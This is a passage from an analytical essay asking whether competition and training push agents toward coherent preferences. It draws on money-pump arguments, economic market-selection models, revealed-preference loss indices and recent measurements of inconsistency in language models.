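One objector said that agents also lose out by forgoing free money. Suppose an agent has the egg and can swap it for the album, then swap the album for the egg and a dollar. John Wentworth had suggested that agents with gaps in their preferences should trade only for things they strictly prefer. Thornley observes that an agent following this rule would refuse the first swap and miss the dollar. Under Thornley's own rule, an agent considers the options it has already turned down, so it must also plan ahead to collect the dollar.

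Finally, an agent with a single gap is almost an expected-utility maximizer, and one commenter took this as a sign that advanced agents will be close to coherent. Thornley agreed about the single gap, but an agent can have any number of gaps, and an agent with many may behave quite differently.

### Costing nothing and costing little

The slack argument differs from Thornley's. In the same discussion, one commenter said it was easy to imagine an extremely powerful AI that satisfies the axioms except about one tiny thing that never matters. Thornley replied that this was a separate objection from his. His agents can avoid dominated strategies even when an adversary knows their preferences and controls the offers, as long as they can anticipate those offers. According to the slack argument, the agent may lose something but can bear the loss.

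The bicycle wholesaler illustrates both claims. It has no settled rate of exchange between stock and cash, which alone need not cost it anything. In March it traded 1,000 bicycles and $300,000 for 1,250 bicycles and $200,000. Under Thornley's rule, it would refuse in June to go back to 1,000 bicycles with only $295,000. But someone in the finance department would have to know what the company gave up in March. When each department looks only at its own problem, probably nobody does, and the company needs slack to cover the $5,000 loss.

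Cyclic preferences are harder to make harmless. A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* noted that an agent with a cycle can also escape money pumps by refusing any trade that would complete the pump. The coffee drinker could keep her pennies this way, but she would have to turn down a cup she prefers to the one in her hand. An agent with a gap in its preferences can refuse without giving up anything it prefers.

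The same commenter argued that a superintelligence good at forecasting should usually be able to avoid money pumps, and that if it ever fell into one, the loss would be small relative to its gains. This is plausible if such trades are rare, but the commenter did not estimate how often they would occur. Another commenter described flipping a coin whenever the difference between the options seemed too small to justify the effort of thinking about the decision. Doing this saves time but leads to some inconsistent choices.

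The coin-flipping policy makes sense for a poor person as well as a rich one. Wealth does not by itself make an inconsistency less worth repairing. If stopping a $10 yearly loss is worth $200, as in the earlier example, a $150 repair is worth making whether the agent has $1,000 or $1 million. If each extra dollar matters less to the rich agent, that applies to both the money it spends on the repair and the money it saves. The richer agent may even be more likely to become consistent, because the poor one may not have $150 to spend.

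Spare resources make more difference when repairing an inconsistency means giving up something other than money. If the wholesaler forces its two managers to agree on what a bicycle in stock is worth, one of them may resign. An AI that rewrites its preferences has to give up one of them and might damage others. An agent in that position has a reason to tolerate a steady loss, and how long it can do so depends on how much it has and how quickly it replaces what it loses.

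## The view that it depends on what the environment rewards

How long an agent can sustain a steady loss also depends on how much its rivals lose. If the bicycle wholesaler wastes $5,000 a year on contradictory orders while every other wholesaler wastes $10,000, it may well be the one that grows. Market selection, the process by which some agents or firms gain resources while others shrink or disappear, could make a population of agents more coherent even if no agent inspected its own preferences and no developer corrected them. Economists have argued since the 1950s about whether competition has a similar effect on firms, and several concluded that the answer depends on what the environment rewards.

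### Travellers from Chicago

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict that the travellers who keep moving will be on it, although none of them had any foresight. If someone moves the petrol to a different road, some of the stranded travellers can drive on, and the pattern of traffic changes without anyone choosing a new route.

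Firms can change as a group in the same way. Suppose wages rise and every businessman tells a researcher that he hasn't adjusted his workforce. Alchian points out that firms with fewer workers per machine now have lower costs and are more likely to survive, so the average firm will end up with fewer workers per machine anyway.

Alchian left foresight out of the travellers' story because he thought "maximize profits" was useless as advice under uncertainty. One investment may have a higher average return and another a narrower spread of returns, and neither can be called the profit-maximizing choice. A coherent agent still has a way to choose between them. But in Alchian's account, a firm's survival depends on the profit it actually makes, whatever its reasoning, so a lucky firm with incoherent preferences can do as well as a lucky firm with coherent ones.

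In Alchian's account, an agent survives as long as its profit is positive. He compares competition to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everyone is loafing. On this view, an agent that loses $10 a year out of a million is in danger only if its rivals do so much better that its profits turn into losses.

He also warned against treating long survival as proof of good decisions. In an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair plays until the winner of the first toss loses his lead. About a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. If they left the game to their heirs, about a dozen would still be playing after a thousand years. We can therefore infer little about a company's management from the fact that it has survived for a century, unless we know how many companies started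 out and what risks they took.

Edith Penrose objected that competition would not exist unless entrepreneurs were already seeking profit. According to HET Website's *The Maximization Debates*, Alchian replied that she was confusing the profits firms intend to make with the profits they actually make, and that only the profits they actually make keep them in business.

Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, drew a stronger conclusion from a similar argument. Firms may decide by habit or even at random, but they will prosper and expand if their decisions happen to match those of a well-informed maximizer. Otherwise they will lose resources, and can survive only if someone outside supplies more. Economists can therefore treat surviving firms as if they maximized their returns. Businessmen deny that they do this, but Friedman thought asking them was about as useful as asking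 people in their eighties why they had lived so long.

*One analogy can hide another* (2009) says that both evolutionary economists and defenders of profit maximization now claim Alchian as an ally. But *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017) points out that his claim was milder than Friedman's, because he expected selection to produce only firms that are better than their rivals. If Friedman is right that surviving firms maximize their returns, they have no circular preferences that cost them money. Under Alchian's milder claim, a firm can keep such preferences until a sufficiently better competitor appears.

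### What selection needs

Sidney Winter examined Friedman's argument in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964). Hodgson's *Optimisation and Evolution* (1994) describes the paper as an attempt to identify the circumstances in which selection could favour maximizers. Economists usually take three objections from Winter's paper.

The first is that behaviour has to be stable. If a haulage company picks the best routes by chance this year and bad ones next year, its good year lets it buy more lorries, which it then sends on bad routes. An agent with cyclic preferences can be similarly lucky. Its preferences stay the same, but in a year when nobody offers it the trades that complete the cycle, it loses nothing and grows as fast as a coherent agent.

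Profit also has to lead to growth. A family firm with high margins may pay all its profits out to the family and stay small, while a worse-run rival borrows and expands. Selection then increases the worse-run firm's share.

Finally, competition can favor a maximizer only if one is already among the competitors. Alchian had made much the same point, that only actions somebody has tried can succeed. If every agent on sale has the same cyclic preference, it puts none of them at a competitive disadvantage.

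The argument can work where these conditions hold. In later models by Winter and Richard Nelson, firms fund their growth from their own earnings, and the profit maximizers grow fastest and eventually dominate.

Even then, selection may be slow, because luck can obscure the losses from inconsistency. Suppose an agent's results vary by 20% from one period to the next, independently each time, and it loses 1% a period to inconsistency. After n periods it has lost about n%, while luck has typically moved its results by about 20√n%. The two are equal after 400 periods. Few firms last that long if a period is a year, but if a period is a second, 400 periods take less than seven minutes.

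Persistent luck can distort selection more than luck that averages out. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which performance depends on skill and on luck that carries over from one period to the next and is occasionally extreme. Over time, the very best results come increasingly from luck, and selection can work against the most skilled firms. The article also covers models by Carroll and Harrison in which a weaker strategy that becomes established early is never displaced.

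It also uses the idea from evolutionary biology that a harmful trait can "hitchhike" on a useful one. If customers choose an AI agent for its excellent code, they also get any circular preferences it has about hotel bookings. Selection can separate the two traits only if someone offers an agent that codes equally well and books hotels consistently.

Schaffer shows in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that a firm with market power may gain on its rivals by giving up profit if doing so hurts them more. For example, one of two large cement companies might flood the market with cheap cement, losing $1 million itself but costing its rival $3 million. The company is then more likely to fail than before, but also more likely than its rival to survive. Flooding the market is a mistake for a company that cares only about profit, but a company that cares about its position relative to its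 rival can do it with consistent preferences.

### A coherent trader who loses everything

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied traders rather than firms. They began with complete markets, in which people can trade claims that pay out if a particular event happens, for every possible event. They show that in such markets only beliefs and discount factors determine who survives in the long run. A trader's discount factor is the weight he gives to consumption next period compared with consumption now, so a more patient trader has a higher one.

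Suppose someone tosses a fair coin every period. Ada thinks the chance of heads is 0.5 and Ben thinks it is 0.6. They are equally patient, and both have log utility, so consuming an amount c gives them utility ln c. A trader with log utility consumes a fixed share of his wealth each period and spends the rest on securities in proportion to the probabilities he assigns. Ada therefore spends half her savings on securities that pay if the coin lands heads and half on those that pay if it lands tails, while Ben splits his 60 to 40.

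They pay the same prices, so when the coin lands heads, Ben's wealth relative to Ada's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. When it lands tails, the factor is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. One of each leaves him with 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of his former relative wealth, a fall of 4% in two periods. More exactly, the logarithm of his relative wealth falls on average by

0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.0204

per period, or about 2%. His relative wealth halves in about ln 2 / 0.0204 ≈ 34 periods.

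This is a typical result, and Ben may do better for a while. He has about a 30% chance of having gained on Ada after 34 periods, but only about a 3% chance after 340, by which time his wealth relative to hers will typically have fallen to a thousandth of what it was. Starting with a thousand times Ada's wealth would only delay this. She would typically catch up in about 340 periods, because Ben loses a share of his wealth rather than a fixed sum.

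Yet Ben is coherent. His probabilities add up to 1, so nobody can make a Dutch book against him, and he maximizes expected utility every time he trades. He loses because he is wrong about the coin. Selection in this market works against inaccurate beliefs, and would do so even if every trader satisfied all the axioms.

An incoherent trader could even outlast Ben. Suppose Cleo knows that the coin is fair but loses 1% of her wealth each period in circular trades with people outside this market. She falls behind Ada, but her wealth grows about 1% a period relative to Ben's.

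A more patient agent can also make up for its mistakes by saving more. If Ada saves 95% of her wealth each period and Ben saves 98%, his wealth relative to hers grows by about 1% a period despite his mistake.

Selection comes closer to favouring coherence when traders can learn. Blume and Easley find that, other things being equal, markets favour traders who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, provided they did not rule out the truth at the start. Ben may use Bayes' rule and still fail this condition, because if he begins certain that the chance of heads is 0.6, no run of tosses will change his mind.

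Among Bayesians who can learn the truth, those with fewer unknowns to estimate do better. Someone who knows that the tosses are independent has to estimate only one probability, while someone who suspects that each toss depends on the last has to estimate two, and does worse while learning that the extra caution was unnecessary.

These results can fail when markets are incomplete. For example, if two farmers cannot insure or bet against a bad harvest, one who greatly overestimates the chance of a bad harvest may save more as a precaution and, after some years, be richer than his better-informed neighbour. Whether overestimating the risk makes him save more depends on his utility function, and Blume and Easley find that utility functions can affect who survives when markets are incomplete. In later work on asset prices, they add that even in complete markets, the survival conditions they and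 Alvaro Sandroni had identified were necessary but not sufficient.

An agent that spends most of its time on negotiations, purchases and contracts deals in few things that resemble Arrow securities. It may never meet anyone able to trade against its mistakes or inconsistencies.

### Firms that outlive the profit maximizers

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, reached the opposite conclusion to Friedman's. They define profit as the expected total of everything the owner withdraws from the firm, with later withdrawals counting for less. In their model, a firm that maximizes profit is certain to go bankrupt eventually, while other firms have a chance of lasting forever.

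The model follows a firm's capital, which rises and falls with random earnings and falls when the owner takes money out. The firm fails when its capital reaches zero. In the simplest case, earnings have a constant average m and variance s per year, the owner withdraws a constant amount w, and the firm starts with capital y. If m is greater than w, the probability that it never fails is

1 − exp(−2(m − w)y / s).

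If m is not greater than w, the firm eventually fails however much it starts with.

Suppose a firm earns $100,000 a year on average, with a standard deviation of $200,000, and pays out $60,000 a year. If it starts with $500,000, it has a 63% chance of surviving forever. With $1 million, the chance is 86%.

If the firm also lost $10,000 a year in circular trades, the effect would be the same as paying out $10,000 more. Its chance of survival would fall from 63% to 53% with $500,000 in reserves, but only from 99.8% to 98.9% with $3 million. This supports the slack argument, because large reserves make a small, steady loss almost irrelevant to survival, as long as the firm still earns more than it pays out and loses in these trades.

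A profit-maximizing owner does not build up such reserves. Dutta and Radner assume that each extra dollar kept in the firm is less useful than the one before, so the owner's best policy is to withdraw nothing until capital reaches a certain level, then withdraw everything above it. Because the firm's capital can never rise above that level, a long enough run of losses will eventually use it all up. The owner accepts this because preventing it would cost her more in forgone payments than it is worth to her.

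Dutta and Radner argue that whether investors will fund a firm that doesn't maximize profit depends on how much more it could return than they require. Suppose a company could return $1.30 in present value for each dollar invested, and competition for funds means that investors will accept $1.10. The founder can give them that and leave some of the remaining 20 cents in the company as a reserve. A company that could return at most $1.10 can't do this. Competition for capital therefore puts the most pressure on firms that can barely attract funding, while the most productive firms can attract it without maximizing profit. If the same holds for AI agents, those with the greatest advantage over their rivals will be under the least pressure to eliminate small inconsistencies.

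Because new firms keep arriving, the permanent survivors accumulate. If nine profit maximizers start up every year and last 20 years on average, there will usually be about 180 of them in business. If one cautious firm also starts up every year, with an even chance of lasting forever, there will be about 500 permanent survivors after a thousand years, and the number keeps growing. The proportion of maximizers tends to zero, but the permanent survivors take about 360 years to outnumber them, so Friedman's prediction could still look right over a few decades.

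Dutta and Radner also admit that takeovers might limit how much capital a manager can hoard. Friedman's argument holds in their model if anyone can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, since no investor would then accept less than the best return. This exception may matter more for AI agents than for firms, because a developer can copy a trained model much faster than anyone can copy a company. Each copy still needs hardware and customers, however.

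But the firms that survive can have coherent preferences. An owner who cares only about keeping the firm alive will withdraw nothing and choose the projects with the highest ratio of average earnings to variance. Dutta and Radner write down a utility function for such an owner, and she can consistently maximize its expected value. They contrast their firms with those of Nelson and Winter, which follow rules of thumb because maximizing is too hard. Their result shows that selection may favour one consistent goal over another, which undermines Friedman's claim about profit, but it doesn't show that inconsistent firms do well.

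### When selection would favour coherence

These economists studied profit, accuracy and caution, and a firm or trader can lack any of them while satisfying every axiom. Their arguments still suggest what would have to be true for competition to favour coherent agents over incoherent ones:

1. The inconsistency causes losses in situations the agent actually meets. An observer could check this by recording the offers an agent receives and what it loses on them.
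2. The agent bears those losses itself. Friedman's argument fails for an agent whose owner or government keeps topping up its account.
3. Agents that lose less gain resources or customers as a result. If customers pay no attention to the losses, or profitable agents do not expand, coherence brings no advantage in numbers.
4. Behaviour persists. An agent that chooses well this year has to go on doing so, and its copies or successors have to inherit the habit.
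5. A more coherent competitor exists and is no worse in ways that matter more. Cleo gained on Ben because her knowledge of the coin was worth more than the consistency she lacked.
6. The losses are large enough to show up through ordinary luck before conditions change.
7. Margins are thin. An agent that earns far more than it needs to stay in business can survive losses that would ruin a marginal one.
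8. Agents cannot make up for the losses by using market power to hurt their rivals.

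## How much inconsistent choosers lose

Competition can't remove an inconsistency that causes losses too small to show up in an agent's results, and the agent may not bother to correct it. Some economists have calculated how much an agent that otherwise chooses well loses from a small mistake. Others have searched records of people's choices for inconsistencies and estimated the resulting losses.

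### Small errors near the best choice

George Akerlof and Janet Yellen (1985), in *Can Small Deviations from Rationality Make Significant Differences to Economic Equilibria?*, considered people and firms that come close to maximizing but fall slightly short, which they called near-rational behaviour. Their argument relies on smooth curves being almost flat near the top, so a small step away from the maximum loses very little height.

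Suppose a shop pays $20 for each lamp and sells 100 − p lamps a week at a price of p dollars. Its weekly profit is (p − 20)(100 − p). This is highest at a price of $60, when the shop sells 40 lamps and makes $1,600. If it charges 60 + e instead, its profit is

(40 + e)(40 − e) = 1,600 − e².

Charging $1 too much costs the shop $1 a week, $2 too much costs $4, and $4 too much costs $16, which is still only 1% of its profit. Halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter.

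The same is true of any smooth function f with a maximum at x*. For a small error e,

f(x* + e) ≈ f(x*) + f′(x*)e + ½f″(x*)e².

The slope f′(x*) is zero at the maximum, so the loss is about ½|f″(x*)|e², which economists call a second-order loss. It is small because the agent is close to its best choice, regardless of the agent's reserves. If most inconsistencies were like the lamp shop's mistake, even an agent with few resources could persist with them.

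The effect on other people can be much larger. At $60, the customers pay $800 less in total than they would have been willing to pay. At $61, that gain falls to $760.50, so the shop's mistake costs its customers $39.50 but costs the shop only $1. The losses differ this much because $60 maximizes the shop's profit but not the customers' gain. An agent may therefore have almost no reason to correct a mistake even when the people it deals with have a strong reason to want it corrected.

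If some shops charge too much and others too little, the effects on customers largely cancel out, but this doesn't happen when many firms make the same mistake. Akerlof and Yellen found that behaviour which costs each firm very little can noticeably change the whole economy. *Demand Disturbances and Aggregate Fluctuations* applies their idea to a competitive economy in which a rise in demand would raise prices and leave output unchanged if every firm maximized. If some firms instead respond by hiring and producing more, which costs them little, output fluctuates with demand.

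### Where the losses stop being small

Akerlof and Yellen's argument assumes that the agent's choice is close to her best option. The coffee drinker has no best option, because she would pay to swap whichever cup she holds. If her preferences were weaker and she would pay only a tenth of a cent per swap, she would lose just as much after ten times as many swaps.

The lamp shop also repeats its mistake, and charging $1 too much costs it $52 a year. But it sets only one price at a time, so it can't lose more than $1 a week this way. The coffee drinker can go round her cycle as many times a week as she finds people to trade with.

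Losses also grow in proportion to the error when the best choice is the most extreme one available. Suppose someone has $1,000 in a savings account that pays 2% and owes $1,000 on a credit card that charges 20%. She should use all her savings to pay off the card. Each dollar she leaves in the account costs her 18 cents a year, so leaving $10 there costs $1.80 and leaving $1,000 costs $180.

### Putting a price on two shopping trips

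Economists usually have to infer people's preferences from what they buy. If a household buys one basket of goods when it could have afforded another, economists say it has revealed a preference for the first. The generalized axiom of revealed preference forbids cycles of such preferences in which at least one rejected basket was cheaper than the one the household bought instead. Sidney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies this axiom exactly when all of them can be explained by a utility function that ranks more goods above fewer. The axiom tests only completeness and transitivity, so a household can satisfy it and still violate independence.

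Suppose a household makes two shopping trips. On the first, coffee costs $5 a bag and nuts cost $10, and the household buys 4 bags of coffee and 8 of nuts for $100. On the second, coffee costs $10 and nuts cost $5, and it buys 10 bags of coffee and no nuts, again for $100. The second basket would have cost only $50 on the first trip, and the first basket only $80 on the second trip. So the household has revealed a preference for each basket over the other.

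A trader could profit from this if she started with the first basket in stock. On the day of the first trip, she sells the household that basket for $100 and buys the second one for $50. On the day of the second trip, she sells the household the second basket for $100 and buys the first one again for $80. She ends with the same stock she started with and a profit of $70.

Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, turn this profit into an index. Write p·x for the cost of basket x at prices p. If the household buys x at prices p and x′ at prices p′, and the two purchases conflict, its money pump index is

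[p·(x − x′) + p′·(x′ − x)] / (p·x + p′·x′).

Here that is (50 + 20)/200, or 35%. For a longer cycle, the figure is the total saved by replacing each basket with the next one in the cycle, divided by the total spent on all the baskets.

The formula's numerator equals (p − p′)·(x − x′), the change in prices multiplied by the change in the basket. If prices never change, the index is zero, however erratic the household's tastes are. If both changes are small, so is the profit. For example, a household might buy 50 units each of two goods that cost $1, then 55 of the first and 45 of the second after their prices move to $1.01 and $0.99. The household spends about $200 over the two trips, and a trader could make only 10 cents from them. Halving both changes would cut her profit to a quarter, as with the lamp shop's error. But if prices moved back and forth every minute and the household shopped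 each time, she would make $72 a day.

Afriat's efficiency index measures how much the household's budgets must shrink to remove the conflict. For a given number e between 0 and 1, the household counts as preferring the basket it bought to another only if the other would have cost no more than e times what it spent. The index is the upper limit of the values of e that leave no cycle. In the example, once e falls below 0.8, the $80 basket no longer counts as affordable on the second trip and the cycle disappears. The index is therefore 0.8, and a consistent household would score 1.

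Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects to reading Afriat's index as the share of money wasted, which would be 20% for this household. He finds this reading in most empirical papers that use the index. In the example, which has the same proportions as one of his, the household could have bought the same two baskets for 35% less by swapping the trips on which it bought them. Afriat's index leaves out most of this saving because it is calculated from only the weakest link in a cycle.

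*Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) supports a narrower interpretation, which Echenique also recommends. Whatever utility function we attribute to the household, it could have done as well for about 20% less on some trip. Under the best-fitting function, it wastes no more than that on any trip. The index therefore describes the household's worst trip, and occasional inconsistency can lower it as much as frequent inconsistency. In Echenique's comparison, a shopper who switches to a second set of tastes once in ten periods and one who switches every other period both score 0.8.

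*Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) adds up everything a trader could make from a shopper's whole record. By this measure, the occasional switcher could lose 6% of her spending and the constant switcher 30%.

Lanier and colleagues prove that, even when there is no trader, the total equals the least the shopper can have overpaid under any well-behaved utility function, provided that her satisfaction adds up from one period to the next. But a consistent shopper can have a positive total too. Suppose a student buys one bag of coffee at $5 and, a year later, with a salary, buys ten bags at $6. Swapping the two purchases would have saved $9, but the student couldn't afford ten bags at first. The money pump index doesn't count this case, because the two purchases don't conflict.

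### Three months' worth of conflicts

Echenique and colleagues applied their index to the grocery purchases of 494 households at four shops in a large Midwestern city between June 1991 and June 1993. They grouped purchases from 14 categories of goods, such as coffee, cereal, eggs and ice cream, into 26 four-week periods. They found that 396 of the households violated the axiom at least once. Through the typical violation, a household could have lost about 6% of its spending, or $12.80 if it spent the average of $213 a month.

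That 6% is an average over violations, not the share of their grocery money that households lost. The households that violated the axiom had about three conflicting pairs of periods each, out of the 325 possible pairs among 26 periods. If the three pairs have no period in common, they cover six periods, and 6% of the spending in those six is about 1.4% of the total. That is about $3 a month, or 0.1% of a monthly income of $3,000.

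Even these violations may come from errors in the price data. Echenique and colleagues used shelf prices, but some customers paid less with coupons. When they allowed for errors as large as the typical coupon discount, they could not reject the hypothesis that every household was consistent. Their test is lenient by design, but even when they assumed errors a fifth as large, it rejected consistency for only about 5% of the violations.

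A household that satisfies the axiom may still be inconsistent. When Echenique and colleagues simulated households that divided their budgets at random, only three or four of the 494 violated it. Very erratic behaviour can therefore go undetected in grocery data of this kind.

Poorer households had more severe violations than richer ones. This counts somewhat against the idea that people become careless when they have money to spare, although the data don't show whether the richer households were more careful or had less trouble with coupons and prices.

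### Consistency and household wealth

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) tested 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. Each participant made 25 decisions online. Each decision was how to divide a budget between two accounts, and points were usually cheaper in one account than in the other. The computer then picked one of the accounts, with equal chances, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, it picked one of the 25 decisions and paid the participant €0.25 a point for it, up to a maximum of €25.

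The participants' average score on Afriat's index was 0.881. People with high incomes scored 3.3 percentage points higher than people with low incomes, but still well short of a perfect 1. Choi and colleagues point out that a perfect score doesn't rule out bad decisions. Someone who puts everything in the first account every time is perfectly consistent, even though in many rounds the second account offered more points with the same probability.

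Choi and colleagues then compared the scores with wealth in 517 households, using the score of whoever mainly handled the household's finances. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 18% more wealth among households with similar income, education, occupation and family structure. Other versions of the analysis gave estimates between 15% and 19%. The main estimate is imprecise, with a standard error about two-fifths of its size, but a relationship this strong would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.017).

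Choi and colleagues think the test captures a general ability to make good decisions, and that this ability helps people build wealth. The relationship between consistency and wealth hardly changed when they accounted for earlier income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness or how long people expected to live. Consistent households also kept less of their wealth in checking and savings accounts and more in housing, which had large tax advantages in the Netherlands.

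But wealth could also make people more consistent. Someone who isn't worried about the rent may have more attention to spare for an online experiment, and controlling for income doesn't rule this out. A third factor, such as reasoning ability, could also explain both. Each additional correct answer on a three-question reasoning test was associated with about 12% more wealth, and controlling for the scores somewhat weakened the link between consistency and wealth. Testing lottery winners before and after they won would help to show whether money improves consistency. To test whether consistency increases wealth, researchers could teach a random half of a group to choose more consistently and follow everyone's savings for some years.

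Even if consistency does build wealth, inconsistent people needn't be losing money through cycles. A person who chooses carelessly between two accounts may also forget to claim a tax deduction, and the forgotten deduction could account for their lower wealth. The study is therefore weaker evidence against the slack argument than it first seems. It suggests that inconsistent people tend to be poorer, but it doesn't measure how much their inconsistency costs them.

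### Money that nobody took

Both indices measure potential losses. Echenique and colleagues call their trader "a fictional character", and the households in their sample paid the same shelf prices as everyone else. Neither index measures whether real traders collect such money, which depends on markets. The household in the coffee and nuts example could have saved $70 by swapping its baskets, but only if it had known both sets of prices in advance and been equally happy to have the nuts on the later date.

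The indices can also understate how much an exploiter could take. They count each conflict once, at the prices that happened to occur, but someone who controls the offers can repeat a cycle. Lanier and colleagues show that a trader who knows only how often each price and each basket occurs can, in the long run, make as much per period as one who knows the whole sequence in advance. This makes exploitation easier than Bales suggests, at least if the victim's habits stay the same and he is willing to buy from the trader.

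Some studies measure money that people actually lost. Choi and colleagues cite research on credit cards, phone plans, health insurance and workplace savings schemes in which people chose options that were plainly worse for them. But these losses may come from ignorance or inattention, and each study covers only a small part of a person's finances.

To measure an agent's loss rate, a researcher would need records of every offer it received (including those it refused), what it paid, and its total resources. She would also need separate evidence of its preferences, such as rankings it gave before and after the trades, to distinguish inconsistency from a change of taste. The clearest losses would come from trades that left the agent with exactly what it started with, but less money. Few households keep such records, but an AI agent's logs could contain most of them, and researchers have already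 applied the same kind of index to language models.

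## How inconsistent language models are, and whether training corrects them

Researchers can test a language model's consistency much more easily than a household's, because a model will answer as many questions as they can pay for. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for probabilities and calculated the guaranteed profit a bettor could make from the answers.

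### Betting against 15 models

Andrews and Sarkar used 100 stock-days, each pairing one company's shares with one date between August and December 2025. The models received the previous 60 daily returns but usually not the company's name. The next day's return could fall into one of four ranges: a drop of more than one standard deviation, a smaller drop, a rise of less than one standard deviation, or a larger rise. These ranges can be combined into 14 events, such as "a small drop or a small rise", not counting the impossible event and the certain one. Each question normally went to a separate session, so the model had no access to its other answers. Across all variations, the study collected 365,100 answers.

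Suppose a model gives event i the probability p_i. A bet of b_i on the event costs b_i p_i and pays b_i if it happens, and a negative b_i is a bet against it. Let M_ij be 1 if event i happens under outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The guaranteed profit is then

max over b of [ min over j of Σ_i b_i (M_ij − p_i) ], where Σ_i |b_i| ≤ 1.

The bettor chooses the bets that maximize the worst-case profit. The limit on the total stake keeps this profit finite, and the profit is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent.

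In one unusually bad case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small drop in a share price, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to either. The first two add up to only 0.7833. A bettor can buy a $1 ticket on each of the two small moves for 78.33 cents and sell a $1 ticket on the combined event for 81.67 cents. Whatever the share price does, the payouts cancel and she keeps 3.34 cents. The three tickets stake $3, so her profit is about 0.0111 per dollar staked.

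The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. A bettor could lock in an average profit of 0.002067 per unit staked against it, compared with 0.1994 against Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent. These profits are hypothetical measures of inconsistency, since nobody traded with the models. Rounding can't explain them, because the models gave four decimal places, so rounding could produce a profit of at most 0.00005.

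The models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence. Andrews and Sarkar measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 or 0). The scores ranged from 0.1966 to 0.2157, while the guaranteed profits differed by a factor of almost 100. More accurate models tended to be more coherent, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But out of 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in coherence and only 32 in accuracy. A customer who picked a forecaster by its track record could easily end up with one much less coherent than the alternatives without noticing.

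### Fourteen questions in fourteen sessions

Irrelevant remarks made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent, in some cases by a factor of ten. The researchers added a note from the user asking for the forecast, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way." Most of the seven notes significantly increased the guaranteed profit. The largest increases came from two notes, one from a user who felt optimistic about the stock and one from a user who knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of about 70%. That gut feeling might justify moving every forecast a little, but not giving probabilities that don't add up.

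Useful information had mixed effects on the model's coherence. The model became more coherent when told how many of the past returns fell in each range, but less coherent when told to count them itself and adjust the result, or when given a news headline about the company. Questions that linked two stocks or several days produced larger guaranteed profits than questions about one stock on one day.

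When the model answered all 14 questions together, its incoherence almost disappeared, so it could evidently make its answers agree when it saw them all. The bicycle wholesaler had a similar problem, because its sales and finance managers each looked at only one part of the business. An AI agent that works through thousands of separate sessions may be inconsistent in the same way, and a bigger budget would not by itself bring the answers together in one session.

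Averaging over repeated questions helped only a little, because the model gave the same answer all five times to 95% of them. Most of its incoherence is therefore stable, and a bettor who found a profitable set of questions could probably use it again.

These results all concern beliefs rather than preferences. A model can have perfectly transitive preferences and still give probabilities that don't add up, and the reverse is also possible. Andrews and Sarkar tested only stock returns, and they used a single model for the experiments with notes and grouped questions.

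### Ladders of better and better outcomes

Evidence about preferences is more divided. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and checked whether a single utility function could account for the choices. They reported that more capable models had more coherent values. Omohundro and Yudkowsky's arguments would lead us to expect this, but a correlation with capability doesn't show that losses caused the increase in coherence.

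Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, objected that a utility function fitted to a fixed list of choices may not predict any new ones. They wrote better and worse versions of each outcome they took from the earlier study. Seven versions might range from a law that lets people criticize the government only in private to one that lets them do it anywhere. A model that prefers the middle version to an unrelated outcome should also prefer the better versions to that outcome. If it prefers A to B and an improved A to A, but B to the improved A, its preferences form a cycle.

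Ajayi and colleagues used 100 ladders, each ranking versions of an outcome from worse to better. They had models compare every version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. A model passed on a ladder and an outcome if it chose better versions over that outcome at least as often as worse ones. The 16 model configurations passed 59.5% of the time on average, with scores from 10.1% to 80.1%. Yet when the models compared two versions from the same ladder, they picked the better one about 97% of the time. They could tell which version was better, but didn't reliably apply this when comparing versions with other outcomes.

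The pass mark is so strict that a model that chose the seven versions 10, 20, 35, 50, 48, 75 and 90% of the time would fail because of the small dip from 50 to 48%. A smooth rising curve fitted most of the results well, so the models were far from choosing at random.

The test is lenient in another way, because a model that always chooses the ladder's outcome, or never does, also passes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, but only 58% of its results showed a statistically reliable rise, so some of its passes may come from ladders on which the improvements made no difference. The model also helped write the ladders, which may have favoured it. The lowest score came from a model with only the first stage of training, although 87% of its results showed a reliable rise. The researchers read that model's preferences from exact probabilities, which reveal even a tiny dip.

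Coherence did not increase steadily with size. In the GPT-5.4 family, the smallest model passed 25.3% of the time, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Letting the models reason before answering raised these figures to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%, so the smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it. But reasoning lowered the score of another model, GLM-4.5-Hybrid, from 79.5% to 70.7%.

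Ajayi and colleagues admit that size is a poor guide here, because developers often train small models to imitate larger ones. The two studies may also both be right, since a capable model could rank a fixed list of outcomes more consistently than a weaker one and still fail to extend the ranking to altered versions. Extending the ranking matters more for an agent that keeps meeting new offers.

### Portfolios, and a game with a penalty

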